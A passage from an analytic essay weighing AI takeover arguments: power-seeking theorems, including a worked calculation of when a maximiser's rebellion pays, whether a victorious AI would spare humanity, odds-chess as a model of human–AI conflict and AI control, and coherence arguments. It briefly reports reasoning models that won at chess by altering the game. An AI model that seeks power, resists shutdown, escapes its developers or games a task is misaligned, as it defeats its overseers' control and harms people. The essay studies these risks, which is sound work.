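His second objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of states. The machine can move freely between them but can never leave, and in each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of every other region, and by the theorem most rewards now favour going in. In the four-outcome example, this is like replacing A with 97 end states, so that committing becomes optimal with probability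 97/100. Either designers have an easy way to prevent power-seeking, or a sensible agent would value the many similar ways of counting sheep alike, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

The best reply is to accept the second alternative and stop counting states. A paperclip maximiser would stay out of Dreamland however many states it contained, because none of them produces paperclips and all would get the same poor score. It avoids shutdown because it expects more paperclips if it stays on, and it seeks energy because it can use energy to make them. Dreamland does not undermine this reasoning, but the reasoning covers fewer agents. It applies to goals that concern the outside world and can always be better achieved with more resources, not to most of the reward functions that someone could write down.

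The third objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards is poor evidence of how that agent will act. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If he adds blackmail and murder to his options, most shuffles of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligence with imperfect moral training could be just as reliable.

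A defender of the theorems can answer that a shuffle represents ignorance. If nobody can check which goal training has produced, it matters that most possible goals would give an AI reason to stay on. As Tarsney says in setting out the argument, before deploying an AI, developers should not be extremely confident that training has removed a tendency most goals would give it. But how much ignorance is reasonable depends on how well training works, and the theorems contain no model of training. Anyone who thinks training usually succeeds can accept the proofs and still expect a machine that lets people switch it off.

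### What Tarsney concedes and denies

Tarsney is responding to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's case. He thinks they are right that nobody had proved the general claim, but that it contains some truth. He doesn't assume that an agent collects a reward at every step. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and it maximises expected utility. (Tarsney takes this as an assumption, and is sceptical of the usual argument that capable agents must be maximisers.)

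From any point in the tree, the agent can bring about some set of probability distributions over the outcomes, and a larger set means more power. Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goal by a random utility function. He assumes that shuffling the utilities among the outcomes never makes a function more or less likely, the same symmetry that gives the 3/4 in the four-outcome example. He also assumes that no range of utility functions has probability zero and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

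With these assumptions, he proves that power attracts such agents. If one position allows everything that another allows and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the extra options extend the agent's reach in every direction, it chooses that position with probability 1. Survival usually gives an agent more options, because a living agent can still do nothing, as a dead one must, but can also act. Resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to extending an agent's reach in every direction, since they help with almost any goal.

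The agent may also run risks to gain power. Suppose it expects a utility of 0.5 in its present position and 0.9 if it gains control, and that a failed attempt gives 0. If p is the chance of failure, the attempt is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × 0.9 > 0.5

Trying to rebel is worthwhile for the maximiser when p, the chance of failure, is below 4/9, or about 44%. If its present position is already worth 0.89, p must be below about 1.1%. So a maximiser that is doing well under human control has much less reason to rebel, unless it is almost sure to win.

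Tarsney's main concession to those who fear power-seeking is about agents that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position gives any maximiser a higher expected utility, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. He therefore expects such power to tempt most maximisers, unless they can expect very good results without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it.

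He denies that anyone can rank all positions by power without knowing something about the agent's goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A shield lets the agent rule out one, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. A booster lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| The agent's goal | Expected utility with the shield | Expected utility with the booster |
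|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the shield, and one that is hard to please prefers the booster. A random agent's more likely choice therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common, and we can't work that out from ignorance. Most real choices are like this, because nearly every action rules out some option that another action would have left open.

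Tarsney also does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random. Those goals might predictably weigh against seeking power, or be close enough to human goals that the systems' power does no harm. One agent's power also does not always reduce another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but are so polite that any of them could change the order just by asking, so each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others.

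A defender of the maximiser argument can accept that the ranking has gaps, because the argument only requires comparing nearly absolute power with a position in which people can switch the machine off. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. The best reply is that nearly absolute power may never be available. If many AI systems of similar strength can block each other, trying to seize control would be risky for any one of them, and Tarsney thinks we could then infer fairly little from convergence about what they would do. The example of the polite friends is less reassuring, because the friends share a goal. When agents want different things and will not give way, he thinks their pursuit of power must be at least partly competitive.

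### What would it cost to spare people?

Suppose an AI does gain nearly absolute power and can always use more energy. The universe has billions of galaxies, so people would need far less than the tenth set aside for them in the 100-unit example. There is a well-known dispute over whether an AI would give up even that smaller share.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people's bodies, and the things they live on, are resources an AI could use. He recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That energy could help an AI begin expanding into space sooner, and so reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range as the universe expands. The usual objection is that there is far more energy elsewhere, but Soares answers that the AI can use both.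 The AI could also kill people without touching their bodies, since surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would freeze the Earth.

He adds that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that removing them may be easier than guarding against a rival. Some readers object that people haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that people can't yet turn a cow's atoms into something they would rather have, and that the horse population fell sharply once there were cars. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them.

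The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should quantify this. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to it. Killing everyone would mainly save time, because keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. A very powerful AI would also need almost no resources to guard against human rivals.

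Christiano argued that if sparing people took only about a trillionth of an AI's resources, a very slight preference for or against people would decide whether it did so. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend vastly more than that on protecting the environment or on respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks that AI preferences will probably be messy too, and that an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. An AI might also spare people as a form of trade. Someone elsewhere might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might spare people as a precaution, since doing so would take few resources.

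Even so, he thought an AI takeover was about 50% likely to involve billions of deaths. He attributed most of that risk to causes other than indifference. AIs at war with one another might not spare people if doing so meant a delay of a few days, which could lose them the war. A fairly weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to win. Other AIs might have goals that people's survival would obstruct, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

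Soares answered that his post concerned only an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He thought it moderately likely that a real AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he didn't count that as sparing anyone, because he expected the AI to build an improved replica. People who love nature might likewise redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals. He also expected a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, which would leave little time for the wars that Christiano feared.

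Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, took on the claim that the sheer size of the Solar System makes people safe. If an AI built a shell of collectors around the Sun, it could leave a hole for the Earth's share of the light. That share is the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

(Earth's radius)² / (4 × (distance to the Sun)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

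Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had a fortune of $170 billion, and the same fraction of it is about $77. Yudkowsky argued that nobody should expect $77 from Arnault merely because he is rich, since he would also have to want to give it.

People might hope to pay for the sunlight instead. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage implies that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky gives a worked example with hot dogs and buns:

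| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Hours for 30 of each, without trade | Hours for 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they exchange 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia saves an hour and Sylvania saves five. But this calculation assumes that Sylvania continues to exist, so it doesn't compare trading with Sylvania to taking its land. If Freedonia could produce more on that land than it gains from trade, a selfish Freedonia would do better to take it. Likewise, human labour would give the AI a reason to leave the Earth its sunlight only if people could make more with that sunlight, by the AI's own standards, than the AI could. Yudkowsky thinks that would be odd.

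Critics in the comments pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Others replied that he gives to causes he chooses, and that an AI would have no special reason to choose humanity. That reply is weaker if the AI learned its values from human writing and instructions, because people would then be an unusually likely thing for it to care about. Another commenter complained that the essay never addressed Christiano's argument. Yudkowsky said that he was refuting only the argument from size, and that any prediction about Arnault depends almost entirely on the condition "if he wanted to".

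The two arguments are therefore compatible. As with the survival bonus in the 100-unit example, a maximiser spares people if the value it places on their survival, w, is greater than the share of its resources needed to spare them, c. Because the universe is so large, c is very small, but it isn't zero, so an AI with w = 0 takes the sunlight, as Yudkowsky argues. If c is a billionth and w is a millionth, the AI leaves people alone, as Christiano argues.

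Soares and Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction requires w to be almost exactly zero, or to attach to some replica of humanity instead of to living people. It also requires the AI to be a strict enough maximiser to act on a gain of a billionth. Yudkowsky expects training to give an AI a utility function with many parts, and says that one part that always benefits from more energy would be enough. But a function with many parts also has more chances to include some concern for people, which supports Christiano's argument. His argument requires that concern to be for actual people and to survive as the AI becomes more capable. Soares thinks that producing such concern would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano's argument also requires c to be as small as he guesses, which assumes that the AI is patient and has no serious rivals.

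In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave rough probabilities for these assumptions if misaligned AIs had already taken over. He thought it about 85% likely that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that a slight motive would not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a delay, or too busy racing one another. They might also never get round to keeping people alive, just as people and organisations neglect easy things that they care very little about. Even if they did, they might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

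He put the chance of extinction at about 25% and expected about half of all people to die when he also allowed for deaths during the takeover and for AIs that actively want to kill people. He called these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, so the figures are best read as one researcher's judgement.

One reader of the notes accepted the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10–15%. He imagined an AI that loses one unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it can use. It would give up eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. He thought training had only about a 1% chance of producing such an AI, because developers who could make an AI care that much would probably have prevented the takeover.

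Greenblatt's estimate also allows for outcomes in which a large part of humanity dies and the rest survives. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Levin says he thinks such outcomes are unlikely, because people would not wait passively while an AI's factories made the Earth uninhabitable. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If people fight back, sparing them would also require holding them off without killing them. That might take trivial effort for an AI far stronger than everyone else, but it could take a lot of effort for one that was only just strong enough to win.

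## Does superhuman chess show that a stronger mind gets its way?

People would probably fight an AI that was taking what they need to live, so the forecast of extinction also depends on who would win. According to premise 2 (success), a sufficiently capable AI would win. Nobody can test this directly, because no machine is better than people at everything. Proponents usually cite chess, where programs have outclassed the best human players for more than 20 years.

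### From Kasparov to Stockfish

Yudkowsky first drew the comparison in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He was too weak a player to tell the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, from those of an ordinary grandmaster. To guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so he would give the same answer for both. His belief that Kasparov was the better player was a prediction about the result of the game. He expected it to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov, and a draw or a loss would be evidence against that belief.

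His other example was a passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport in a city she doesn't know. She can predict that they will arrive without knowing whether her friend will turn left or right at the next junction. Astronomers, by contrast, predict where the planets will be by working forward step by step from their current positions. The passenger can skip the steps only because she knows that her friend wants her to catch the flight, plans well enough to get her there and knows the roads.

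In his 2016 Stanford talk, Yudkowsky used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for cases where we can't predict a smarter agent's moves but can predict that it will succeed. The term is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who described how hard it is to write about minds greater than one's own. When he tried, an editor told him that no one could write that story.

A reference article, *Vingean uncertainty*, explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't predict them all, but they knew it would try to win because they had written the rule by which it chose its moves.

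The article then describes a second program called RandomBlue. Suppose a player facing Deep Blue thinks there is a 60% chance that its next move will be A, a 30% chance of B and a 10% chance of C. RandomBlue picks its move by a lottery with those chances, and does the same on every turn. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays C, she should conclude that C is better than she thought, whereas if RandomBlue plays C, the lottery has probably landed on a bad move. Her forecasts of single moves therefore leave out her knowledge that Deep Blue picks moves because they lead to wins.

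A stronger mind has no advantage in a domain so simple that people already know the best play. At noughts and crosses, an adult who knows the game can always draw, however intelligent the opponent.

Yudkowsky has used the comparison for different purposes. In the Stanford talk, he used it to introduce a problem for an AI that rewrites its own code, which would have to trust a smarter successor without checking each of its choices in advance. Later, in the talk transcribed in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he applied it to a conflict between humanity and a smarter AI. He said he couldn't predict how the conflict would go for the same reason he couldn't predict how a listener would lose to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

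The website for his and Soares's 2025 book generalises this on a page called *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*. Stockfish's victory is easy to predict even though its moves are hard to predict, and the page says "so too" of AIs that steer the real world. It restates premise 2 by claiming that the smarter these AIs are, the easier it is to predict that they will reach the outcome they are steering toward.

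### How often does Stockfish win?

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If D is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen. The gap is 818 points, so Stockfish's expected score against Carlsen at his peak is

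1 / (1 + 10^(−2.045)) ≈ 0.991

A win is worth one point and a draw half a point, so an expected score of 0.991 is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. Stockfish would average 0.991 if it won 99.1% of the games and lost the rest, or if it won 98.2% and drew the rest. The second is more realistic, because top players draw so often. According to the essay, Carlsen's one point in a hundred or so games would almost certainly come from two draws. The 0.991 figure is rough, because chess programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

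A rating gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.91, a gap of 800 gives 0.99 and a gap of 1,200 gives 0.999. So when two players start with equal forces, greater skill makes success more reliable, in line with premise 2.

However, a chess game can only be won, drawn or lost. A narrow win counts as much as a crushing one, so a program that wins has already reached the highest possible score. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, made a similar point about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo played to maximise its chance of winning, even if only by half a point, and a bigger margin did not raise its score.

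A chess engine only has to beat its opponent, but a paperclip maximiser is trying to make as many paperclips as possible. It could defeat every opponent and still make far fewer than the best possible plan would. The conclusion about extinction depends on a much more skilful agent both beating its opponents and getting close to the optimum, and chess is evidence only for the first.

### Where the world differs from a chessboard

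Everyone knows what a chess program is built to achieve. If nobody knows an AI's goal, we learn very little from the prediction that it will achieve that goal. We learn nothing from it if we work out the goal afterwards from whatever happened, because then every outcome counts as a success.

*Vingean uncertainty* suggests a partial solution to this problem. If explorers found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could tell that someone had designed it to carry electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for. But this inference relies on instrumental convergence, and chess is no evidence for that.

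Chess also has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. In his AlphaGo essay, Yudkowsky argues that a domain with poorly understood rules should favour the smarter side even more. Someone in the 11th century shown the plans for an air conditioner would not see why it would cool a house, because he would not know how pressure affects heat. Similarly, people might watch everything an AI did without seeing where it was leading. Yudkowsky's main example of a poorly understood domain is the brain of a person whose job is to keep an AI confined.

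But the AI would not know all the rules either. Leela Chess Zero, a strong neural-network chess program, learned from a huge number of games that computers could play out quickly and exactly. No AI could practise overthrowing humanity in that way. A very clever person in the 11th century could not have invented the air conditioner by thought alone, because the physics behind it took centuries of experiments to work out. A powerful AI might need far fewer experiments than people did, but we can't infer how many from its record at chess.

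Another difference is that chess skill is useless away from the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, noted that a novice can't imagine everything a top chess program might do in the game, but knows that it won't knock over the board. Premise 2, by contrast, is about machines that are good at persuasion, engineering and strategy, and that can act outside any one game. In 2025, researchers found that some reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before they answer) tried to win at chess by altering the game instead of playing it.

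### Do chess programs have goals?

Some critics reject the comparison altogether, arguing that chess programs don't have goals. After training, a chess program gets no reward for winning. It doesn't object if its opponent makes an illegal move, and it doesn't look for more games to win. Assuming that the program is trying to win is an excellent way to predict which legal move it will choose, but it doesn't help predict anything else.

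The critics argue that many utility functions agree with "win" on every legal chess move but differ about everything outside the game. Only a few would make the program seek victory in the wider world, and training can't select those few because it scores only chess moves. The critics expect the same of other AI systems, since every training environment is narrower than the world.

A member of MIRI's staff who worked on *The Problem* replied that they had never heard anyone there say that a chess program would become dangerous with enough training. The staff member said *The Problem* used chess to answer people who say that AIs will never beat humans at mental tasks, or will never pursue one end consistently over many steps. On this view, chess programs do pursue a goal, but they are safe because they can only output chess moves, which are few enough that a person could check in advance that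 none is harmful. Nobody could check everything a general AI might output.

The critics answered that an AI's goals depend on what its training rewards, not on the range of its outputs. A language model can output any text, they argued, but one trained to play chess very well would not come to want victory outside the game if the training never rewarded that. The MIRI employee's point about training environments is relevant here, because companies are spending heavily on simulated environments for AI systems to practise in, and the training of a general AI may therefore be much broader than that of a chess program.

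The reply is a large concession. If chess is only an example of what machines can do, it shows that a program can have superhuman skill and apply it consistently to one end, but it does not show whether a very capable program will also acquire an aim that extends beyond its training. That depends on how training works.

### Can extra pieces make up for less skill?

Both sides start an ordinary game of chess with the same pieces, but in a conflict with an AI, people would start with the armies, the power stations and the buildings that house the AI's computers. The equivalent in chess is piece odds, a handicap in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses piece odds to explain what greater skill means. Carlsen could start without a rook and still beat most people, and the bigger the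 gap in skill, the more pieces he would have to give up to make the game even.

Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to the public, compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He argued that the details of such a fight hardly matter because the weaker side can't expect to win. In 2023 the blogger titotal tested this comparison in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* He estimated his own rating at about 1100, and Stockfish 14's was about 3549, so under the Elo formula he had about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. He then removed some of Stockfish's pieces and played it at the highest level on the free chess website Lichess.

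| Stockfish starts without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Its queen | Lost only 1 of 10 games |
| Both bishops | 2 wins and 2 losses |
| A rook | About 20 games before his first draw, and 30 more before his first win |
| A knight | Lost every game |

He tried to avoid big mistakes and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. With an extra queen, titotal had 39 points against 30, which is 30% more. If both sides lost all their knights and bishops, he would have 27 against 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to trap him with. An extra rook helped him much less, because rooks start in the corner and usually come into play late, and by then Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

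titotal concluded that some disadvantages are too great for any amount of intelligence to overcome. He didn't claim to know what would correspond to a queen in a conflict with an AI. He thought that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side, but that people might have an overwhelming advantage if they discovered a hostile AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity. One reader replied that a clever AI would not let people discover it until it was sure of winning. In chess, both players know when the game has begun.

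### Programs that practise with fewer pieces

Stockfish was not well suited to this experiment. It chooses moves assuming its opponent will find the best replies, and its developers have tuned it for ordinary games. Without a queen, it loses against best play whatever it does, so its search does little to favour moves that would confuse an amateur.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports a similar problem. The program's ordinary networks played worse and worse as more of their pieces were missing. Without bishops, they neglected weak pawns as though the bishops were still there to defend them. This happened even with Contempt, a setting that makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker than itself.

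*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the solution. The developers trained a new network on games in which Leela started without a knight against a program that imitates strong human players, so the network could learn which positions people tend to misplay. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in odds games, playing the best move matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, and that the side with fewer pieces must often give up even more material to get a chance of winning.

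Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs Leela's odds programs on his home computers, advises a side with fewer pieces to avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4 (*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025). His advice is the reverse of titotal's method, which worked because Stockfish made no special effort to avoid exchanges.

The new networks did far better than earlier programs. The best earlier result against grandmasters at knight odds and a similar time limit was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The table gives some of Leela's results since 2024, with draws counted as half a point.

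| Leela starts without | Opponents | Time for each player | Games | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 18 | 83% |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 16 | 88% |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14 | 68% |
| A rook | Players in the world's top 50 (average rating 2714) | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 59 | 75% |
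| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem (average rating 2166) | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 31 | 71% |
| Its queen, while its opponent lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 34 | 41% |

Nakamura is one of the best fast players in the world. He played the knight-odds match in May 2025 and lost ten games in a row, but still scored 12%. Other players in the top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games, with no wins, according to a post by Kaufman that the forum user Father (2025) quoted. Nakamura had expected the extra rook to matter more than it did. He also drew a match at queen odds, in even faster games.

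The Jerusalem games are stronger evidence than most, because the players had plenty of time to think, played in person and competed for prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, published in December 2025, reports that at rook odds Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela played at blitz speed, on a home computer that was running up to 12 games at once. Its performance rating, meaning the rating that would normally produce such a score against those opponents, was 2321. Against players with master titles it was 2417, about the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster.

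Most of the rook-odds players were between 12 and 23 years old, so they may have been stronger than their ratings suggested. The human winners had to play almost perfectly. Lichess uses Stockfish to score the accuracy of each player's moves, and no human won with a score below 97%. Some players scored 90–92% and lost. Leela tended to reduce its disadvantage gradually, wait for one serious mistake and then win by exploiting several smaller ones.

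In 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat a version of Leela that starts without its queen against an opponent without a knight. The challenger had to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored more than 86% in the first 300 games, with three minutes for each player. Kaufman therefore allowed an extra second for every move, but several grandmasters still failed. Xiong, whose rating in fast chess is above 2700, then won by 20 points to 14, and the next best challenger lost by 32 to 25. This version of Leela used a network trained for rook odds rather than for this handicap.

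Kaufman then opened a second challenge, in which Leela plays without its knights and each side has three minutes. The prize goes to the first player who has at least ten wins and is ahead overall. He expected that winning the prize would probably take a player of about Xiong's strength.

### How much changes with training?

These results undermine titotal's estimate of how much a queen is worth, but not his claim that a large enough advantage will win. His Lichess rating was 1200 in fast games and 1600 in slower ones. According to Leela Chess Zero, by late 2024 Leela played at a level between 2000 and 2700 at queen odds, depending on the time limit. The Elo formula gives a 1600 player an expected score of about 9% against even a 2000 player, whereas titotal won about 90% of his games against Stockfish. By late 2025, people needed to be close to international master strength to break even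 with Leela at queen odds in blitz.

The comparison is rough because the value of the extra pieces depends heavily on how long people have to think. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against top players but only 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela moved at about the same speed in both, so most of the nearly 600-point difference must be due to the human players. Kaufman similarly guessed in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Nakamura would be about level with Leela at knight odds if he had ten minutes and five extra seconds a move.

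This matters for a conflict with an AI because a machine that planned an attack in secret could leave people very little time to respond. If people had months to prepare, they would be more like the players in Jerusalem. For slow games, Leela Chess Zero estimates that an international master rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 at knight odds.

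Leela still loses at larger handicaps. Its developers count a queen as 9 points, a pair of bishops as 7, a rook as 4.6 and a knight as 3, and estimate that each point of missing material lowers its performance by about 70 Elo. Removing both bishops and both knights takes away 13 points, four more than removing the queen, so it should lower Leela's performance by about 280 Elo more.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games at many different odds, drew a comment from someone who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess. They had picked up some strategy from books and chess streamers. They lost several times when Leela started without its queen, but beat it after about nine attempts when it started without both bishops and both knights. Near the end of that game, Leela had so few possible moves that they could check each one for danger, which in effect turned chess into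 one of the simple domains where greater skill stops helping.

The statistics on Leela's handicap games probably overstate its strength a little. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which reports them, suggests that people who keep winning at one handicap tend to stop or choose a harder one, while people who keep losing carry on. Leela also moves quickly, and people tend to copy its pace and play worse than usual.

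The weaker side also has to be good enough to use its advantage. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but only about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who is likely to lose a piece by accident anyway. As a child, titotal used to lose to his father even with an extra queen. The armies and power stations that people control would therefore be worth much less if people used them badly, for example because governments could not agree that there was a threat.

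It is also unclear whether an AI that tried to seize power would be more like Stockfish without its queen or like Leela, which became good at odds games by playing them repeatedly. An AI that tried to escape from its developers might have no chance to practise, and if they noticed a failed attempt, it could lose its only opportunity. A general intelligence may need less practice, though. titotal had no special training in odds games either, but the plan he worked out in advance succeeded at once.

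Similar questions come up in AI control, the attempt to get useful safety research from AIs that may be hostile by confining and monitoring them. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* expresses doubt that odds chess will settle the dispute over control, even though the game looks like a small model of it. Sceptics of control largely agree with its supporters about how likely AIs of roughly human ability are to escape, but they doubt that people could tell good safety research from research that only looks good, and that developers would stop making the AIs more capable.

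### Positions that people judge better than Stockfish

Yudkowsky and Soares think people should rarely trust their own judgement when it conflicts with that of a much stronger player. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* calls an agent "instrumentally efficient" relative to an observer if the observer can't predict any of the ways it falls short of its goal. An amateur who thinks Carlsen has made a bad move should assume they have missed something themselves.

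Yudkowsky took this view of AlphaGo's strange moves after it won its first games against Lee Sedol. When AlphaGo then played badly and lost the fourth game, he added a note saying that it was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that the stage at which a machine is partly superhuman but has flaws people can learn to exploit might last longer than he had thought. He maintained that chess programs had passed that stage years earlier, and that even the smartest person could not see a flaw in their play unaided.

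*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* shows that this claim was too strong. In one of its examples, White has more pieces but no way to break into Black's position, so Black can move the king back and forth until the game is drawn. Chess players call this a fortress. A person can see that the game will be a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning. It corrects itself only when its search gets close to the fifty-move limit, when the game is drawn because each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. According to the essay, Leela does no better.

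The author also encountered the problem in a chess puzzle. He and a friend calculated ten moves ahead, found a fortress and decided that the position was a draw. Stockfish's evaluation was different at first, but it changed to a draw when they went through the engine's suggested moves one by one.

A reader gave a plausible reason why the weakness had lasted. Stockfish's developers test each change by having versions of the program play each other, and fortresses are so rare that recognising them had not won enough games to justify the extra complexity. This supports the essay's main point that an AI could have weaknesses obvious to a beginner and still win a struggle for control. Premise 2 requires the AI to succeed overall, and a flaw that seldom affects the result doesn't prevent that.

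A known weakness may still be useful to someone who can steer the game towards it. The forum user Father, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082, described playing 14 games against Leela in which it started without a rook. His account appears in the discussion under Kaufman's report on the Nakamura matches. He tried to block the position with pawns and then moved his pieces back and forth, in one game for 125 moves. He lost nine games and drew five, against a program that beats players in the world's top 50. Leela's odds programs often accept a draw by repetition when they are still behind, so the draws are not all due to a weakness in its judgement.

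Father never won, but he drew five of his 14 games, for a score of 2.5. A draw earns only half a point in chess, but in a conflict with an AI, a permanent stalemate that left people alive would be worth much more to them.

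## Must a capable agent act as if it had a utility function?

Stockfish and Leela play to win because people built them to. According to premise 1 (maximising), any sufficiently capable AI will act as if it maximises some utility function, however its makers build it. The best-known argument for this premise is that an agent whose preferences fit no utility function will sometimes throw away things it wants, and that a capable enough agent will have stopped doing so. This argument doesn't depend on any facts about computers. Writers on AI safety call it a coherence argument, where preference coherence means having preferences that fit a single utility function.

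### Preferences that lose money

In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky described someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Berkeley, rather be in San Jose than San Francisco, and rather be in Berkeley than San Jose. A utility function that fitted these preferences would have to satisfy

U(San Francisco) > U(Berkeley)

U(San Jose) > U(San Francisco)

U(Berkeley) > U(San Jose)

Together these imply that U(Berkeley) is greater than itself, so no such function exists. If she cares enough about each move to pay $20 for a taxi, she takes three rides and ends up back in Berkeley with $60 less. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would never leave the agent worse off, by its own standards, and would sometimes leave it better off. Staying in Berkeley dominates the round trip.

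The example doesn't tell her which city to like best. Any of the six possible rankings would keep her out of the taxi.

Yudkowsky's other example adapts a famous puzzle known as the Allais paradox. It offers two choices:

- **1A:** $1 million for certain, or **1B:** a 90% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.
- **2A:** a 50% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing, or **2B:** a 45% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.

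Most people choose 1A and 2B. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring 1A to 1B means that

u₁ > 0.9u₅ + 0.1u₀

and preferring 2B to 2A means that

0.45u₅ + 0.55u₀ > 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₀

Subtracting 0.5u₀ from both sides of the second line and doubling the result gives

0.9u₅ + 0.1u₀ > u₁

which contradicts the first line. No values of u₀, u₁ and u₅ fit both choices, however little or much someone cares about the extra $4 million.

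Either choice is reasonable by itself. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) suggests asking whether the next $4 million would improve your life at least one-ninth as much as the first million. If so, you should choose B both times, and if not, A both times.

To extract money from someone who makes the usual pair of choices, Yudkowsky uses the fact that the second choice is the first preceded by a coin flip. He imagines a switch that starts at A. If the coin lands heads, the player gets the gamble the switch selects, 1A or 1B; otherwise she gets nothing.

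1. Before the flip, she faces a choice between 2A and 2B. She prefers 2B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B.
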